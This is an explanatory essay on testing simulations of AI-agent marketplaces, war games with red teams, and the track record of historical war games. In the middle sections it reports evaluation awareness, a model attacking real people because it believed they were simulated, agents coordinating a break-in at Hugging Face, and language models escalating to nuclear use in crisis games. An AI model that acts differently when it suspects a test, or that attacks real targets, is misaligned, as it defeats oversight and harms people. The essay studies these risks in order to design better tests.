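Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times, many more than the three or five runs in several of the market experiments. Even 30 runs give a rough answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether prices collapse. If the true share of runs with a collapse is p, the 95% margin of error after n runs is about

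1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5, the margin of error is 18 percentage points after 30 runs and 5 points after about 384. More runs reduce only the error from chance. If the wording of the instructions is causing the collapses, repeating runs with the same wording won't reveal it.

Ye and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the claim, because checking every wording with every model would be impractical. A study that only suggests an idea needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. Researchers should say in advance what they will vary and what would count as the same result. If a finding holds only under certain real conditions, such as one type of social network, they should limit the claim to those conditions. If it depends on something irrelevant, such as bullet points in the prompt, they should say that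 it comes from how they built the simulation.

### Simulating the AI agents themselves

The marketplace operator has an advantage over a social scientist because many of its real sellers and buyers will be AI agents. If the simulation uses the models that sellers will deploy, the operator doesn't have to check whether a language model behaves like a person. Sensitivity to wording is also worth measuring, because real sellers will write their instructions in many ways, and the simulation should include a realistic mix of them.

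The simulated agents may still have different tools, memory or information from the deployed ones, and a provider may update the model a week after the test. People also still decide when to switch off an agent that is losing money, and human shoppers decide whether to come back. For these decisions, the operator has to show that the simulated actors resemble people.

The simulated market around the agents can also be wrong. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose a method for studying risks from groups of AI agents that ends by comparing the simulation with data from deployed systems. They also want a model to both reproduce a result and identify the process that caused it. For example, hiding rivals' prices lowered prices in one of the market experiments, so the operator should look for the same effect in real records.

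### Evaluation awareness

An AI agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a simulation. A model's ability to tell when it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the same figure.

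The model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audits of the model found signs inside the network, in 43% of transcripts, that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

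The effect could be large enough to make a test useless. Suppose agents manipulate prices in 1% of simulated runs and suspect a test in 96% of all runs. If they never manipulate prices when they are suspicious, all the manipulation happens in the other 4% of runs, where the rate is 0.01/0.04 = 25%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate in deployment would be 1%, but the overall test result would be the same in both cases. Comparing runs where agents suspect a test with runs where they don't would help, but models don't always write down their suspicions.

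Market simulations are probably easy for agents to recognise, because real sellers rarely have a supply cost of exactly 1.00 and a list of all their rivals' prices for 20 rounds. The operator could make the test more realistic by giving agents real market records in the format they would see after launch. It could also record the prices agents propose on the live site, without applying them, and compare them with the prices the agents set in the simulation. Nobody would react to the proposed prices, so this comparison would test each agent's decisions but not the interaction between agents.

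Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. The operator should therefore take a simulated price-fixing scheme seriously, and be more cautious about a simulation in which every agent behaves well.

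### Hypotheses and forecasts

Some critics think simulations with language models should be used only to generate hypotheses. Language models aren't people, so a result that holds under every change of wording could still be wrong about people. Ye and colleagues accept that these simulations provide weaker evidence than studies of people, but they argue that a result that holds across several models deserves more weight than one that doesn't.

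That is reasonable, but agreement between models can be misleading because they are trained on similar text and may share the same errors. For now, the critics' position seems safer for predictions about people. The case for forecasting is better when the simulated actors are the AI agents that sellers will use, but it still needs evidence from a real market.

A simulation's results can be useful as hypotheses even if they aren't forecasts. For example, if a simulation suggests that price wars start when sellers have already paid for their stock, the operator can check its records for this pattern or try a different payment rule in one product category.

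To justify using a simulation for forecasts, its builders would need to record predictions before the outcomes are known and show that those predictions were more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming recent trends will continue. They would need to do this several times with the same settings, including at least once after a change in policy. A simulation tested only in stable periods may not accurately represent how people and agents respond to change.

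The operator could begin testing the simulation while the agents' share is still growing. It could fit the simulation to the first three months, when the share rises from 5% to 10%, and use it to predict the next three, when the share reaches 20%. At 20%, agents would be on both sides of only 4% of purchases, compared with 64% at the 80% share expected after a year. A good prediction at 20% would therefore support a forecast for 25% or 30%, but it would be weak evidence about 80%.

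### A checklist for readers

These questions can help a reader judge someone else's simulation from its written report.

| Question | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| What claim does the simulation support? | The claim covers "AI agents" or "people" in general, but the test used one model in one market. |
| Did the modellers test the code on cases with known answers? | The report doesn't mention any, or other teams can't get the code and instructions. |
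| Which data did they keep for testing? | They used the same data for calibration, or the language model could have read it in training. |
| Which inputs affect the conclusion most? | The modellers varied only the random numbers, or guessed the most important inputs. |
| How many runs, wordings and models did they try? | There were only a few runs, with one wording and one model. |
| How did they compare the actors with real ones? | Judges found the actors believable, but nobody compared numbers. |
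| Could the AI agents tell that it was a test? | All the agents behaved well, and nobody checked whether they were suspicious. |
| Has another team obtained the same result? | The only replication reused the original code, so it could have repeated the same mistakes. |

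## Designing a war game with a red team

The simulated sellers described so far could set prices, buy stock or write short notes. A real seller who is losing money can also lobby a regulator, hire a lawyer or look for a loophole. The players in a war game can try any of these, and so can the red team, whose job is to defeat the plan. They take turns, and an adjudicator decides what each move leads to.

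The exercise is useful because the players have conflicting aims. The manager who wrote a marketplace's rules thinks about what they should achieve, while a player who loses money under them looks for loopholes. Players can also explain why they made a move and which alternatives they rejected. But organizers can't use a war game to estimate how likely a move is, since a different group might never have thought of it.

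### Preparing the game

Organisers start with a question narrow enough to play through in a few hours. The marketplace operator has to decide whether to limit AI agents to 20% of decisions, so it could ask how people might get round that limit and what would happen if they did.

Each role needs an aim, the power to act on it and information the others lack. The adjudicator can play parties with little to decide, such as couriers.

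| Role | Aim | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers (one large, two small) | Stay profitable | Their own costs and how they set prices |
| Operator | Keep buyers and sellers on the site | Orders, cancellations and the list of registered agents |
| Regulator | Keep prices competitive | Complaints from the public |
| Model provider | Sell more use of its AI model | How much each customer uses the model, and the date of the next update |
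| Red team | Push prices in a major category below cost for a day while the operator thinks its limit is working | The operator's full plan |

Each player sees only part of the game, because players who could see everything would solve problems that real firms couldn't. The red team, however, knows the operator's plan, because a limit that works only while it is secret won't work for long.

A move should be short enough for players to react before the situation has changed completely. In this game a move lasts three months, because the agents' share can double in that time. Slower responses, such as a regulator's investigation, can take several moves.

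The red team needs freedom, or the game will only confirm what the organisers already believe. In this game it can act as any outsider, such as a software firm or a dishonest seller, within a stated budget. It can't change fixed facts, such as what goods cost, and the adjudicator must give a written reason for rejecting a move. The red team describes its moves instead of trying them on the live site, and the organisers don't publish details that would help a real attacker.

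Researchers can also have a red team attack working agents in a controlled setting. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes six AI agents that had email accounts and unrestricted control of a computer's command line. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses, and found ten vulnerabilities. This kind of test needs no adjudicator because researchers can observe what the agents actually do, but a test of six agents can't show how thousands would affect a market.

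### Three moves in the marketplace

The game starts in month 6, when the agents' share reaches 20% and the operator imposes its limit. It might go like this.

In months 6 to 9, the operator stops registering new agents and opens a waiting list. Sellers on the list complain that registered rivals can reprice every hour. The red team, acting as a software firm, offers the waiting sellers a tool that suggests prices and lets an employee accept hundreds of them with one click, so that officially a person makes every decision.

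In months 9 to 12, many sellers on the waiting list buy the tool. The operator's dashboard still shows 20%, which the operator reports to the regulator. The model provider, whose model runs both the registered agents and the new tool, can see usage growing fast but keeps quiet because the growth comes from its customers.

In months 12 to 15, the provider releases a faulty update, and prices start falling below cost. The operator pauses every registered agent, but sellers with the tool keep undercutting each other.

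The limit was supposed to slow the spread of agents, but sellers hid them, so the operator lost track of how many there were. Suppose the tool sets 30% of prices and registered agents set another 20%, so that AI sets half of all prices. If agents also make 20% of purchases, an agent buys at an AI-set price in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of purchases, not the 4% the operator expects. The pause stops only two-fifths of AI pricing because it applies only to registered agents.

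The system dynamics model could not have revealed this problem, because it was built on the assumption that sellers would obey the limit. Under that assumption, a 20% limit would cut the review backlog by almost 80% after two years. After the game, the operator might count a price as an agent's decision whenever a person accepts nearly every suggestion, or require providers to report usage. The operator should then play the game again, because the red team will look for a way around the new rule too.

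### Free and rule-bound adjudication

In this example, the outcome depends on how many sellers buy the tool in the second move. If the adjudicator rules that few do, the limit holds and nobody discovers the problem with the pause.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) traces the debate about how to adjudicate war games back to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian war game of the 1820s that used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Adjudication can be rigid, where fixed rules and data determine the result, or free, where experts decide. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the outcome.

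For the marketplace, a rigid rule might be that half of the waiting sellers buy any tool that costs less than a week's lost profit. Such rules are quick and consistent, but they can't cover moves nobody has invented yet. Free adjudication can handle any move, but the result may depend heavily on the adjudicator's judgment that day. The U.S. Army War College (2026) is using language models to create detailed scenarios for a game inspired by the free adjudication tradition.

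Epstein measured this effect with AI models as adjudicators, using 378 player actions from nine games, all following a fixed script. Each player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein then had each model rule on every action again, keeping the die rolls the same. The outcome changed for 3% to 6% of actions under semi-rigid adjudication and 14% to 16% under free adjudication.

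With the roll fixed, an outcome changes only if the roll falls between the two targets. If the rolls are evenly spread, the share of changed outcomes is the average gap between them divided by 20. A share of 15% means a gap of about three points on the die, or 15 percentage points in the odds. When the AI started from a rulebook, the gap was only about one point.

Changes to individual rulings can cancel out in the totals. A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, so 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. A conclusion that depends on a few rulings is more fragile, and one of the exercise's published findings rested on 15. If each ruling independently has a 15% chance of changing, the chance that all 15 stay the same is 0.85^15, or about 9%. With a 5% chance of change, it is about 46%.

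Epstein tested consistency, but a rulebook can produce consistent rulings that are wrong. Human adjudicators may also be more or less consistent than these AIs. Still, free adjudication seems best for a first game, when the operator wants surprises, and semi-rigid adjudication for later games that compare policies.

When the experts disagree, they can follow a procedure that Epstein attributes to the game designer Mouat. Everyone estimates the odds privately, then all reveal them at once, and a small group uses the median. If five people put the chance that most waiting sellers buy the tool at 5%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%, the median is 65%, while the average is only 54% because of one sceptic. In Epstein's test, the spread of estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile, although Mouat considers it useful information. Because the ruling about sellers is so important, the organisers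 could play the remaining moves twice, once with each outcome.

### Records and debriefing

Epstein cites the war-gaming researcher Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator "the dominant player" because whoever decides the results controls the reality everyone else sees. Organisers should therefore record the adjudicator's decisions as carefully as the players'. For each ruling, a notetaker can write down the move, the odds, the reason and the main assumptions. Without this record, adjudicators may forget what they assumed earlier and allow events that break the game's rules.

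Downes-Martin also considers the reasoning behind players' decisions more valuable than the decisions themselves. In the debrief, each player should explain what they knew, what they expected others to do and what would have changed their mind. The operator would then learn that the model provider had seen the problem three months before prices fell. A record of moves would not show this, because the provider chose to do nothing.

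### One game or many

If one red team in five would think of the price-suggestion tool, a single game has a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten games with different red teams have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10). Repeating the game with the same people would help much less. Changing the adjudicator matters too, because otherwise every game depends on the same person's assumptions.

One game can be enough to find a serious loophole, since the operator can check afterwards whether it exists. Comparing policies takes many more games. If prices collapsed in three of five games without the limit and one of five with it, that would be weak evidence that the limit works. If the four collapses fell at random among the ten games, at least three would land in the group without the limit about 26% of the time.

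### Exercises about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running games about AI policy, began in 2018 as free-form role-play and gained a formal structure in 2019. Teams play governments and AI companies racing to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies often emphasised safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Theft of AI models or technical secrets was among the most common events, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

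The evidence from the 43 games is limited because it consists of what three senior facilitators, who also helped write the paper, remembered in a structured interview. They did not count how often each pattern occurred. The game also puts the players in a race from the start, so it can show how a race might go wrong but not how likely a race is.

The research organisation RAND has run shorter exercises with more policymakers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. All of them played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week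 later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading worldwide.

The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China was responsible, they wanted to be ready to pre-empt it in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if it was rogue agents, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have reached.

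Participants also asked what secondary effects their emergency measures would have on the economy and society. The exercise could not show this because RAND had written the second turn in advance and nobody played the companies or members of the public affected by a shutdown. A third turn based on participants' own decisions, with people in those roles, would have tested second-order consequences better.

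RAND's programme has grown quickly. RAND researcher Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used the same format for a scenario called Viral Uplift, which led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning. Canada's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI held a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with people from government, academia and business. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most challenging scenarios.

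Robot Insurgency is the only one of these whose published account describes a large population of agents, but the agents were part of the story, and nobody simulated how they would react to one another. The exercise in Epstein's test was about an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This exercise had a similar limitation, because just one of its seven roles represented the entire next generation of AI agents.

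The real incident was unusual in how participation spread among the agents, and a war game can't reproduce that if one player decides for all of them whether to attack. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Participation was above 90% among the 533 agents that had already spent four hours or more using the board when the attack started. To include this spread in the game, organisers could use an agent-based simulation to calculate what the population does between moves.

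### Language models as players

Language models can also act as the players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis game in which eight simulated nations played for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one of five models, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, played all eight nations. Each turn, a nation chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

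All five models escalated in some way, often without warning, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback. These models are now very old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues also warned that details of the instructions they gave the models probably affected the results.

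In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played out nuclear crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models had different styles, according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*. Google's Gemini, for instance, deliberately acted unpredictably to intimidate its opponent.

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. At first the players chose their own aims and avoided war. They also avoided it when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

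There are at least three explanations for AI escalation. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training text that contains much more about nuclear threats than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the goals the game gives its players. But their game differed from Payne's in two main ways, and they ran each version only a few times.

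| | Players choose their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players invent their moves | No nuclear attacks (League and Dawson) | Nuclear attacks (League and Dawson, with a goal for Red only) |
| Players choose from a menu | Not tested | Nuclear use in 95% of games (Payne) |

The top row suggests that a goal can be enough to cause escalation. Filling the empty cell would show whether a menu that includes a nuclear strike can also cause it. League and Dawson propose testing all four combinations with one scenario and a fixed version of one model, and they expect this to take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs per combination, each margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points.

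The explanations may also combine. An instruction to win a dispute could make a model draw on the aggressive strategies in its training text. League and Dawson found some evidence that models repeat what they have read. In a set of Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation.

Other evidence suggests that a game's design can produce its result. *Age of LLM* (2026) pitted models against each other in a strategy game and at first interpreted the nuclear launches as a failure of deterrence. It withdrew this interpretation because the game's early-warning signal had never gone off, so the losing model could not have known that it needed to counterattack.

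If every seller in a marketplace simulation is told to maximise profit, a price war may result from that wording rather than from the model's default behaviour. The operator should rerun the game with the vaguer or more cautious goals that real sellers might give their agents.

### Many runs and controlled changes

In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie see war games as a way to study how people think, so they call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by AI as war games. League and Dawson reply that AI's behaviour under pressure is worth studying too, because AI will increasingly help to make real decisions. League and Dawson's argument is stronger for the marketplace than for nuclear war, because agents in the marketplace will set prices themselves.

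Language models also make it possible to run hundreds of games in a few hours and to change one thing at a time, whereas no organiser could give a group of people exactly the same experience twice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same record of nine rounds of a worsening crisis and asked only for the tenth decision. Only the language varied, so earlier choices could not explain any difference. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was a move in an academic game. The results may therefore reveal more about how models play games than about the advice they would give in a real crisis.

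Running the game more times doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. Researchers also need to check that a model understands the game, because otherwise a simple mistake can look like a bold strategy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) first checked whether models could recall the rules, work out the current state of play and calculate the final result.

It is less clear whether language models make good red teams. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with people in four simulated crises based on real ones. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged in later rounds, and they explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés in a game about the Arctic. The attachés and outside specialists on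 Russia judged how plausible the AI's behaviour was, and they agreed on only some aspects. Even if they had all found it plausible, that would not have shown that Russia would act the same way.

For now, the marketplace operator could use people to find new moves and language models to explore them. Once a human red team has invented the price-suggestion tool, models could replay the game hundreds of times with and without a rule that providers must report usage. The human red team should then attack the rule that performed best, since the models may have missed a way around it.

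## What past war games foresaw and missed

A war game can show the marketplace operator moves that people might make, but not how often those moves match what people actually do. Researchers have tested this by having students act out real disputes and comparing the results with what happened. Military and government games have a longer history, but hardly anyone tracked how well they matched later events.

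### Experiments with real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared forecasts by game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic choice, with forecasts by students using only their own judgment and by groups of students who acted out the conflict. All of them received a description of a real conflict, usually with the names changed, and a short list of possible decisions. In the acting groups, each student took one role, such as finance director or union negotiator. The group then improvised until it reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour, and its decision counted as its forecast.

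*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of kinds game theorists had said suited their methods. These are the combined results for the eight conflicts in which the parties dealt with each other.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
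| American football players' pay demand | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Plan to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance about pay | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
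| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The game theorists did no better than the students who relied on judgment, and those with more experience were no more accurate. This was not what the 77 academics, students and professionals Green asked had expected. Their median guesses were 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-playing novices.

Running several groups improved accuracy further. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, where the government gave in although few groups expected it to.

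### Why acting it out might help

Experts often advise forecasters to imagine themselves in the other side's position. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong tested this advice on nine conflicts. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time after thinking about each party's view, and other students were right 33% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

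One likely reason is that a conflict is a series of responses, and someone forecasting alone has to guess each one. If a forecaster has a 70% chance of guessing each response correctly, the chance of getting four in a row right is 0.7⁴, or 24%. In a group, each response comes from a person who wants something different and has just heard the last offer. Wright suggested another reason in a 2002 commentary, summarised in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). People may not notice that their own experience of conflict is relevant until they are involved in one.

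A sixth conflict in the first study, involving a drug company's board and consumers who never appeared, fits the idea that interaction matters. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) excluded this case because it involved no interaction, which lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%. Armstrong had already written that role-playing suits interactions best, but excluded the case only after the results were known. Role-playing was well ahead on average even with the case included.

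However, the experiments haven't shown that interaction is the cause. Each role-playing forecast came from several people talking for up to an hour, while most of the other forecasts came from one person. A fairer comparison would include groups that discussed the conflict for just as long without taking roles.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the 105 role-playing forecasts don't make it larger, because groups acting out the same dispute share its peculiarities. Still, role-playing beat the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%.

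Critics also worried that researchers might pick conflicts because their outcomes were surprising, which would put anyone relying on judgment at a disadvantage. Green checked whether role-playing helped more with the conflicts that game theorists found hardest. Role-playing reduced errors by 45% for the four hardest and 49% for the four easiest, so there was no sign of this bias. But the eight conflicts may still not be typical of conflicts in general.

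The study also tested game theorists rather than game theory, since there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. In the first study, they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Armstrong, who defended the results against reviewers, had begun this line of research, so he was not a neutral judge. He did invite someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

The fixed list of decisions is the most important limitation for anyone looking for second-order consequences. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict had ended, so it always included the right answer. A forecaster in the middle of a dispute can't be sure that their list does. The experiments show that role-players are good at choosing among known outcomes, but provide little evidence about whether they can discover an outcome that nobody has listed. Red teams exist mainly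 to discover such outcomes, and the evidence that they can comes mostly from history.

### The Naval War College games

Between the world wars, officers studying at the US Naval War College repeatedly simulated a war against Japan by moving model fleets under detailed rules about ships, aircraft and weapons. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, told the college that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

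Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to victory. The players learned that the fleet would have to fight its way through Japanese-held islands under constant attack from aircraft and submarines, so it would need bases along the way. They also learned that both sides would lose aircraft very quickly and that bombs would often put carriers' flight decks out of action.

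The navy acted on much of this. It trained pilots in large numbers and sought flight decks that crews could repair quickly. A student named MacFall devised a circular formation that protected the fleet from every direction, and Nimitz, a fellow student, later persuaded the fleet to adopt it. According to an essay by Friedman for the Hoover Institution, comments on the main game of 1933 led the head of the navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war. The navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45.

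The games missed more than Nimitz said. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, calls the admiral's claim an overstatement and quotes the naval analyst Wayne Hughes, who said the games did not predict the Solomon Islands campaign, the replacement of battleships by aircraft carriers, or how badly outmatched the US Navy would be for most of 1942. Some games began with a surprise attack, but none of those attacks was nearly as destructive as the one on Pearl Harbor.

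Several of the failures had the same cause. According to Friedman, Americans played the Japanese side in these games, using a Japanese fleet and Japanese bases. They could work out which tactics suited those ships and islands, and they correctly expected night torpedo attacks. But they assumed Japan would replace its lost pilots, because any American planner would have, whereas Japan trained only small numbers of pilots until 1944.

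This mistake affected the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. Japan's carriers had too few skilled pilots by then to be dangerous, but Nimitz still told Admiral Halsey to treat them as the main target. The Japanese used them as bait, and while Halsey chased them north, a powerful Japanese surface force attacked the ships covering the American landing. The pilot shortage also led to the kamikazes, since suicide attacks were among the few tactics that poorly trained pilots could carry out successfully. A player who had predicted the shortage might therefore have predicted kamikaze attacks as well.

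The games' contribution to victory is hard to judge. Friedman credits gaming with leading the US Navy to think through a long Pacific campaign, which the British and Japanese navies did not do. But Hanley notes that Japanese commanders also played war games between the wars, so gaming alone can't explain the difference. According to another Hoover Institution essay, Nimitz's remark is part of a myth, and navy leaders often dismissed the games. On this account, the games influenced the war mainly by educating a generation of officers. This is more believable than the claim that they predicted the war accurately, and it fits Nimitz's career.

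### Vietnam and the New Zealand power market

In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held two games, Sigma I and Sigma II, to explore whether growing military pressure would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. Senior officials and officers took part. When the bombing began, the players representing North Vietnam sent more forces south, which left the American side to choose between a larger war and a humiliating retreat.

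Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool* describes an exercise by senior US officers that was probably one of these war games. In the exercise, not bombing North Vietnam worked out better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The government ignored the result. In March 1965 it began sustained bombing and landed its first combat troops, and the North kept fighting. A game lasting a few days could show the first rounds of escalation but not that American troops would still be there eight years later.

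Americans played the enemy in the Sigma games, as they had at Newport, but this time they judged its determination correctly. Playing a foreign opponent doesn't always lead to mistakes, and it is hard to know beforehand which assumptions will be wrong.

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state-owned electricity generator, and a rival company, Contact Energy, wanted to know how firms would behave in the new wholesale market. Green reports that Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of simulated trading sessions. Behaviour in the sessions was so different from what the executives thought sensible that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had been costly for the company. This is one manager's recollection, but it shows that people may reject a good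 forecast because it surprises them.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a large exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It was meant to test new ideas about fighting with better information and faster decisions. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the red team, which played a hostile country in the Persian Gulf.

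Van Riper expected the Americans to intercept electronic messages, so the red team sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the US fleet approached, the red team launched a mass of missiles and sent in small boats, some on suicide missions. In the simulation, the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the fleet and continued, which was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting to train and the exercise had other aims. But they also restricted the red team. For example, they told it to switch on air-defence radars where US forces could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command of the red team in protest. The organisers later acknowledged in their own report that the restrictions had eventually scripted the outcome.

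The red team had found that cheap weapons arriving together might defeat an expensive fleet, but the losses depended on the simulation's assumptions about missiles and defences, so the result did not show that the attack would succeed in reality. The sensible response would have been to check those assumptions and replay the attack. A win after the restart did not show that the new ideas worked, because the red team could no longer try its best moves.

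The marketplace operator could face the same temptation. Suppose the red team defeats the 20% limit in the first hour, with two days of the game left. The operator can restart so that everyone has something to do, but it should record the first result separately and not count a restricted second run as a success for the limit.

### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies, states, hospitals and companies responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. According to the department's draft report, which the *New York Times* published in March 2020, agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states didn't know how to request equipment, and cities differed over whether to close schools. The report also found that the country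 could not quickly make enough masks, ventilators and other supplies.

All of these problems appeared in the response to COVID-19 a few months later. But the death toll was an assumption of the scenario, not a forecast, and using influenza as the disease hid other problems. Laboratories already know how to test for influenza, and manufacturers make vaccines against it every year. The coronavirus was new, and an early shortage of working tests kept officials from seeing where it was spreading.

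The White House said it responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines. The order did little about masks or confused authority. Some of the weaknesses would have taken years to fix, and the first confirmed American case came only about three months after the draft report. Planners had known about several of the weaknesses before 2019, so the exercise may deserve more credit for showing how they would combine than for discovering them.

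### Games that nobody remembers

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened afterwards. If there had been no pandemic in 2020, few people would have heard of Crimson Contagion. A history based on such cases will make war games look more accurate than they are.

Suppose a war college plays 100 games, each produces ten distinct predictions, and one in 20 comes true by luck. That makes 50 correct predictions and 950 wrong ones that people have little reason to mention. In one of the Newport games, submarines made a surprise attack on the battleships at San Pedro, California. No such attack ever took place, but people don't usually count it as a failed forecast. To calculate a success rate, a historian would need every prediction from every game and a rule, written beforehand, for what counts as correct.

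Friedman avoided part of the problem by examining all the surviving games from the college's senior course, while most earlier histories had looked at only a few. But the book examines how the games influenced the navy and doesn't report how many predictions failed. Records of modern games are even harder to obtain. Hanley explains that military institutions and their contractors seldom share details, for reasons of secrecy and commercial interest. Hanley's assessment of a series of modern games at the college is classified.

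The bias can also work the other way. If an operator sees a loophole in a game and closes it, the predicted disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks mistaken. Failures to act on warnings, such as Vietnam, may therefore be overrepresented, because successful prevention leaves little to write about. Scorers can reduce this problem by recording whether anyone changed the plan after a warning and judging predictions separately where the plan changed.

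In 1916, Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske suggested photographing the important positions in hundreds of naval games so that officers could study them like published games of chess. This would have made the record much better. Hanley proposes a modern version, in which institutions would record each player's options, information and choices in a shared format. These records would show how often players reached the same outcome, but only a real event could show whether they were right.

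### People standing in for AI agents

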